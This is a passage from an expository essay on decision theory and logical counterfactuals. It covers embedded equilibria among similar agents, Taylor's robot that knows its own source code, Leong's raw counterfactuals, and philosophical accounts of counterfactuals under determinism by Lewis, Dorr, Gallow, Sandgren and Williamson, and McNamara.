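- In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour goes together with that of others.
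- In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents' behaviour is optimal and stable given the similarities that really exist between them.

Two copies that both cooperate can be in equilibrium in either sense. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the behaviour of their agents approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium as the agents keep interacting, if the agents give some probability to the universe they are in. Under further conditions, the behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium.

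This approach makes progress on recognising copies because the agent doesn't need a list of places where its algorithm runs, or a proof that two programs are equivalent. If a disguised copy behaves as the agent does, the agent gives more probability to universes that link the two, because those universes predict the copy's behaviour well. Meulemans and colleagues also give a reason to expect such links before seeing any evidence. They consider an idealised agent that gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe where two players share a program has a shorter description than one where they have two unrelated programs of the same length, because the description includes the program only once.

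The agent must give every act a nonzero probability, because otherwise some expectations would be 0/0. This condition is called a grain of uncertainty. It excludes a program that has worked out its own output with certainty, which is the case where output counterfactuals are hardest. It is also a weak condition, since the agent can meet it by giving some probability to one universe in which everything happens at random.

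Satisfying the condition doesn't ensure a sensible answer either. Suppose an agent has cooperated with its copy for many rounds, cares only about the next one, and is 99.99% sure that both will cooperate again. The remaining 0.01% covers universes in which both defect and universes in which only this agent does. Cooperating is worth 2. Defecting is worth 1 if both defect and 3 if only this agent does, so defecting looks better if the agent thinks it more likely to defect alone than with its copy. Past rounds can't settle which is more likely, because they are the same in all these universes, so the agent has to rely on its prior probabilities. A prior that favours short descriptions probably gives more weight to universes in which exact copies keep matching, but its effect is less clear for programs that are only similar.

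Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory rather than functional decision theory, partly because they find the latter hard to formalise for agents that make a series of decisions. They therefore treat an act as evidence about everything it correlates with. An agent that follows their rule and has accurate beliefs about the researcher who asks for $100 million would pay.

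## A robot that reads its own source code

An agent that is unsure what its program returns can treat several outputs as possible. In 2020, Jessica Taylor described a robot that has lost this uncertainty. The robot studies physics and discovers that it is a deterministic machine whose source code is a text called A. It then has to choose between two acts, X and Y. It feels that it could do either, and does X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed up to the choice, and A returns X.

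The robot may ask what would have happened if it had done Y. If it was right to think that it could have done Y, there should be a possible world with the same laws of physics in which it does. The robot in that world has the same code and has made the same observations, so A returns Y on them. But the real robot has just run A on those observations and got X, so the supposed world contradicts something the robot can prove. A hardware fault would remove the contradiction, but then the robot wouldn't have chosen Y, and it wants to know what would have followed if it had.

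Taylor doubts that any theory of logically incoherent worlds will help, because reasoning about such a world eventually leads to a contradiction. She offers two ways to avoid using such worlds.

### No fact about the other act

On the first view, counterfactual nonrealism, there are only the acts the robot performs and the observations it makes, and no fact about what would have happened if it had done Y. Before choosing, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can believe material conditionals such as "if I do Y, I will get $10" without yet knowing that they are vacuous. It picks the act with the highest payoff according to these conditionals. Once it knows that A returns X, it also knows that every conditional about Y is vacuously true, so these conditionals are no longer useful.

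This makes it hard for one agent to judge another. Suppose a slow robot takes a $5 bill when it could see a $10 bill beside it, and an engineer with a faster computer had already worked out that it would. For the engineer, every conditional that begins "if the robot takes the $10" is vacuously true, so none of them can show that the robot made a mistake. Taylor calls this a kind of relativism, because what is undetermined for one agent is settled for another that has had longer to think.

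A robot that becomes sure of its act too early can also accept a spurious proof, as in the five-and-ten problem. Taylor also thinks the view leads naturally to a theory in which the agent updates on its observations before comparing acts. Such an agent refuses to pay Omega after the coin lands tails, although before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays.

### A different act, so different code

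Taylor came to prefer the second view, policy-dependent source code. The same source code can't compute two policies, so a robot with a different policy has different code. A robot with code A does X when it observes "my code is A". A robot that would do Y on that observation has some other code, say B, and if it reads its code correctly, it observes "my code is B". The question "what if I had done Y after seeing A?" changes the action but keeps the observation, which would have changed too.

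The error is easy to make because we normally assume that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it has already done. But what a robot sees when it reads its code depends on its whole policy, including what it would do afterwards. Taylor admits that dropping the assumption makes problems harder to analyse.

Oddly, on this view, changing a robot's output on one observation can produce a robot with different code that behaves just as before. Suppose B computes the policy "do Y on reading A, and X on reading anything else". A robot with code B reads "B", so it does X, as the original robot did. To know what a robot would do, we need its output on the observation it would then make. Taylor therefore pairs this view with updateless decision theory, where the agent compares whole policies.

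Different code also requires a different past, in which something led the programmers to write code B instead of A. Taylor expects this difference to trace back to different initial conditions, different laws of physics, different random events or a different place for the robot in the world. None of these is a logical contradiction. A proof that A returns X doesn't create a contradiction either, because a robot that supposes it does Y no longer supposes that it has code A. Taylor concludes that her robot doesn't need Nesov's rule of taking any act it has proved it won't take. She is less confident about Troll Bridge, because the robot might imagine code with a special exception added, and a troll could punish crossing for a reason like that.

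### Lucky worlds

Abram Demski objected that consistent worlds may be the wrong ones to consider. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a left path that pays $10 and a right path that pays $5. After long experience, its code sends it left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that would still send it right after all that experience. Robots with such code might exist mainly in worlds where this problem almost never arises, and where the right path probably pays $100. The robot would then go right because of the imagined $100, even though the path actually pays $5.

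He also sketched how the problem could persist. For each number N, there could be a robot whose code has an exception that makes it go right whenever it has taken at least N turns and gone right on at most 1/N of them. If the worlds that produce such robots vary a lot, and about one in ten is far richer than the real one, then by about N = 10 there is probably an exceptional robot in a far richer world. Whenever the real robot's share of right turns falls to 10%, going right looks good to it because the robot in the richer world would go right. The real robot therefore never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time, and earns around $9.50 a turn instead of $10. Demski said that his account of how such a robot might reason was not rigorous.

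Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is stranger still. If a program that always maximises some quantity were to go right, then either going right maximises that quantity, the program maximises something else, or it isn't a maximiser. Someone who holds the code fixed has to accept the first explanation, which is the hardest to imagine when left is obviously better. A robot that intends to go right on the hundredth turn should instead expect to find that its code doesn't implement a pure maximiser.

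That is a fair point about which world is easiest to imagine, but Demski was worried about what the robot would earn in it. The right path would pay the real robot $5, whatever sort of world usually produces robots that take it. Taylor granted that the example closely resembles the standard smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. Demski came to find her approach more plausible than he had at first, though he still expected it to fail on his example.

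### The same code with one exception

A commenter who helped create Omega, a programming language for counterfactual questions, proposed limiting the change. In the world where the robot does Y, its code is A′, which is the same as A except that it returns Y in this situation. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) defines an operator for Omega that works like Pearl's interventions.

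Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then y to x + 1, so y is 1. What would y have been if x had been −1? An ordinary language stores the number 1 for y, so changing x afterward doesn't change y. Omega stores the definitions of both variables, so it can replace the definition of x and recompute y as 0.

Omega also combines this with evidence. In one example from Tavares and colleagues, a player picks a number, the computer draws one from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. Suppose the player picked 1 and lost. The draw must then have been 3, 4, 5 or 6, and 4 wins against 3, 4 and 5, so the probability that picking 4 would have won is 3/4. Without knowing that the player lost, it would be 3/7.

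A longer example is closer to the robot's situation. Ecologists find a forest overrun with rabbits and ask whether having more wolves earlier would have prevented this. Their program contains a function that advances the two populations one time step. They replace it with a function that does the same thing, except that it adds two wolves at one particular moment. The new function relates to the old one as A′ relates to A, and the ecologists don't need to explain how the extra wolves got there.

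For the robot, somebody does have to explain how A′ got there. Taylor accepted the proposal as a version of her own view that changes the code as little as possible, but another commenter pointed out that if the robot has causes, something in the process that produced it must have been different too. It matters what that was. Here is A′ written out:

```
def A_prime(observation):
    if observation == "my code is A": return "Y"
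    return A(observation)
```

If the programmers installed A_prime at the factory, the robot would read "my code is A_prime". The exception wouldn't apply, and the robot might well do X. For the exception to apply, the programmers would have to write it for a robot that reads A_prime. If A_prime instead replaced A just after the robot had read its code, the robot would do Y. But it would be wrong about its own code, and a predictor who had examined A that morning would have predicted X. Both scenarios are consistent, and they can give different answers about what the robot would have received.

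### Erasing what the agent knows

Chris Leong draws a similar distinction in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. Intervening on the act, which Leong calls surgery, produces a *decision counterfactual*. If we use this method to imagine that someone who defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma had cooperated, they are still the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice, when they "magically cooperate". A *raw counterfactual* is consistent from start to finish, so the person was a cooperator all along.

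Leong thinks only raw counterfactuals describe how things could have been. Surgery approximates them, and is usually the best we can do, because nobody has the data to rewrite a person's past. The approximation fails when the past would have differed in something that affects the payoff, such as a prediction. Functional decision theory changes the prediction as well as the act, but it still supposes that a function f returns b on an input where it actually returns a. Leong would instead replace f everywhere with a function f′ that does return b and otherwise resembles f. He does not specify in what respects f′ should resemble f.

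An agent that knows everything about itself and its surroundings has only one raw counterfactual consistent with its knowledge, the actual course of events. Leong's remedy is to erase some of that knowledge until several are consistent. In the transparent-box problem, an agent facing a full box erases the information about which act it will perform. It must then erase the fact that the box is full too, since a perfect predictor fills the box only for agents who would take it alone. Two possibilities remain:

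- an agent that sees a full box, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000
- an agent that sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000.

Taking only the large box looks better. Leong acknowledges that this changes the problem, which was originally about an agent who sees a million dollars and is now about any agent who reaches the end.

The same method works on the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its average payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, so the best value of p is 0. Leong sees Nesov's rule as a trick that lets an agent behave as though it had forgotten what it will do.

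If an agent forgets too much about how it makes decisions, a counterfactual question can have more than one answer. Suppose agents who take only the large box are then offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and agents who take both boxes are offered a choice between nothing and $10 million. For an agent that has forgotten how it decides, "what would I get if I took both?" has two answers, $1,000 and $10,001,000, depending on the second choice. Leong's solution is to compare policies that cover all three choices. The best policy takes both boxes and then the $10 million.

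He also argues that what depends on an agent's choice is relative to what the agent knows. In his example, two people each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A on hearing either "the other will choose A" or "the other will choose the same as you". If the predictor tells one person the first sentence and the other person the second, both choose A, so both sentences are true. The first person treats the other's choice as fixed, while the second treats it as depending on their own.

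Leong's method needs a rule for what to erase, but he requires only that the remaining options be consistent. On Demski's two paths, a robot that erases its code but keeps what it has learned about the payoffs will go left. If it also erases the payoffs, the lucky worlds can become possible again. One commenter on Taylor's essay thought such choices were up to the designer. That is reasonable for an engineer who only wants a machine that decides well, but less satisfying as an answer to what would have happened.

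### Breaking a law or changing the past

Philosophers face the same choice when they ask about human acts in a world with deterministic laws. Suppose the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe together imply that someone drinks tea. A world where they drink coffee must differ from ours in its laws or in its initial conditions. In 1979, Lewis held that the laws would differ. On his view, history in the nearest such world matches ours until shortly before the choice, when a small event violates our laws but not that world's. Philosophers call this event a miracle. In 2016, Cian Dorr held that the initial conditions would differ. On his view, our laws hold throughout the nearest world, and its history looks the same as ours on a large scale but differs microscopically all the way back.

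A small program shows the difference. It starts with 0.55525, and at each step it multiplies the number by 10 and drops the digits before the decimal point. After three steps it has 0.25. What would be different if the number at that step had been 0.35?

| Step | What happened | One step overridden | Different starting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55525 | 0.55525 | 0.55535 |
| 1 | 0.5525 | 0.5525 | 0.5535 |
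| 2 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.535 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program corresponds to the laws of nature, and the starting number to the initial conditions. Lewis's answer corresponds to overriding a step of the run, as when we hold a register at a value. Dorr's corresponds to running the unaltered program from a different starting tape. Someone who could read only the first digit after the decimal point would see 5, 5, 5, 3, 5 in both altered columns. The robot's code is itself stored in its world. If the code had always been B, the starting tape was different, and if A′ replaced A at the last moment without any cause, something overrode a step.

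Each answer has strange implications. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, repeats Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a true law. On Lewis's account, if someone had given Frank a glass of water during a debate, the law would have had an exception and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. On Dorr's account, if someone had given him the water, the universe would have begun differently.

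These implications cause trouble for causal decision theory, as Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, shows with bets that he adapts from Arif Ahmed. Someone is certain that the laws are deterministic and have no exceptions, and has to choose one of these:

| | No law is ever broken | A law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

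They should surely take a. But on Lewis's account, if they take a, then a law would have been broken if they had taken b, and they would have been paid $11. If they take b, then a law would have been broken if they had taken a, and they would have been paid nothing. Either way, b looks better than a. The same argument works against Dorr if we replace "a law is broken" with "the initial conditions were different".

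### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow wants to say that if the person had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions would have been the same. He evaluates each claim by intervening on a separate causal model. The first model has variables for the choice and for whether a law is broken. The choice doesn't influence the laws, so changing it doesn't break any. The second model has variables for the choice and the initial conditions, and changing the choice doesn't change the initial conditions either.

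If both claims are true, it seems to follow that the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same, which is impossible. Gallow blocks this inference by requiring that every combination of values in a model be possible. Unbroken laws and the actual initial conditions leave only one possible choice, so no correct model can contain variables for the laws, the initial conditions and the choice. His theory therefore leaves open whether the two claims would have been true *together*. A similar treatment of Taylor's robot would allow "if it had done Y, its code would still have been A" and "if it had done Y, it would still have executed its code correctly", but not their combination.

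He also has to show that the choice doesn't influence the laws, although on Lewis's account all the nearest worlds with the other choice contain a miracle. He answers by also looking at several worlds with the *actual* choice, including some where the person makes it in a slightly different way. On Lewis's account those variations need miracles too, while the actual world has none. The actual choice can therefore occur with or without a miracle, so it doesn't determine whether a law is broken.

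Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, raises eleven objections. One is that no other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself, so Gallow can't be measuring similarity in the intuitive sense he claims. Schwarz also asks about a choice described so precisely that there are no relevantly different ways to make it. Gallow replied below the post that a person could make exactly that choice while other things in the world differed slightly.

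Another objection seems more damaging. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is in fact 1. A certain past event happened, and someone who could bet that it never happened doesn't bet. If the number had been 0, the same initial conditions would have led to a history in which the event never happened and the person bets. Now let a variable record only whether some law of this form holds without exception, whichever number it contains. This variable and the initial conditions don't determine the choice, so Gallow's conditions seem to allow a model that contains the variable, the initial conditions and the choice. If we keep the first two fixed and change the choice, the person wins the bet. It would follow that if they had bet, the past event would never have happened. Gallow could exclude such variables as unnatural, but he would need a reason that doesn't also exclude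 his own variable for whether a law is broken.

Schwarz also combines two bets, one that no law is broken and one that the initial conditions are the actual ones. Suppose each pays $1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. (He has each cost $1 when it loses, but then the pair isn't equivalent to the single bet he compares it with.) Gallow's theory recommends accepting each bet but makes no recommendation about a single bet that pays the same total. Gallow had accepted such gaps because he thinks it unclear whether a combination is outside our control when each part is. Someone who leaves a coin untossed couldn't have made it land heads and couldn't have made it land tails, but could have made it land one way or the other. This example shows that control over a combination doesn't always reduce to control over its parts, but it doesn't explain why two sensible bets should become doubtful when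 combined into one.

### Leaving some counterfactuals out of a decision

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) change how an agent uses counterfactuals, not the counterfactuals themselves. In their example, Simone believes that the laws of nature are deterministic. She can bet on H, a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely to be true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that H and the laws together determine that she doesn't bet. Under causal decision theory, the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10, or $9,899.90, even though she can bet without violating the laws only if H is false, in which case she loses.

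Their selective theory has three steps:

1. Exclude every combination of an act and a state of the world that the agent knows would break the laws.
2. For each act, rescale the probabilities of the states that remain.
3. Choose the act with the highest average payoff. An act with no remaining states isn't permissible.

For Simone, step 1 excludes the combination of betting and H being true. This makes betting worth −$10 and refusing worth $0, so she refuses. "If I bet, I would win a car" may still be true, but she gives it no weight. In Newcomb's problem no combination would break a law, so the theory recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does.

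The theory also handles Ahmed's Betting on the Past, which has these payoffs in McNamara's version:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $1 | −$10 |
| Second bet | $10 | −$1 |

Here the laws and H determine that the agent takes the first bet, and the laws and the falsity of H determine that it takes the second. The second bet pays more in both columns, so causal decision theory recommends it, but everyone who takes it under those laws loses $1. On the selective theory, the first bet is worth $1 and the second −$1. Adam Elga has pointed out that the argument for the second bet has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who accepts only one of them has to explain why. Sandgren and Williamson answer that in the betting case, but not in Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the better payoffs would require different laws.

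The theory works well for agents who believe that something determines their choice but don't know which choice it is. It doesn't help Taylor's robot if the robot runs A before acting. Every outcome of Y would then require a broken law or a failure to execute A. If the robot rules out all those outcomes, X is the only permissible act, however bad it is. For example, a robot that had proved it would take the $5 bill would have to take it.

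McNamara instead keeps causal decision theory's rule and lets the context determine which worlds count as nearest. We already do this with other counterfactuals. "If Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons" is true in a conversation about modern arms, and "he would have used catapults" in a conversation about Roman ones. McNamara proposes that a context makes certain questions salient, and that those questions must have the same answers in the nearest world as in the actual one. At Frank's debate, the salient question is whether his law is true. The nearest world where he has a glass of water is therefore one where the law still holds, so his career wasn't a mistake.

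The same constraint helps with a bet on whether a law is true. If that question is salient, the law stays true whichever bet the agent considers, so an agent who is almost certain of the law should bet on it. McNamara argues that the full theory also gives the right advice in Betting on the Past. One drawback is that what an agent ought to do depends partly on which questions are salient, and these might differ between two agents with the same evidence and options.

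If the salient question is what code the robot has, the nearest world where it does Y keeps A and contains a hardware fault. If the question is whether the robot executed its code correctly, the nearest world where it does Y contains different code. If both questions are salient, there is no world left in which it does Y.
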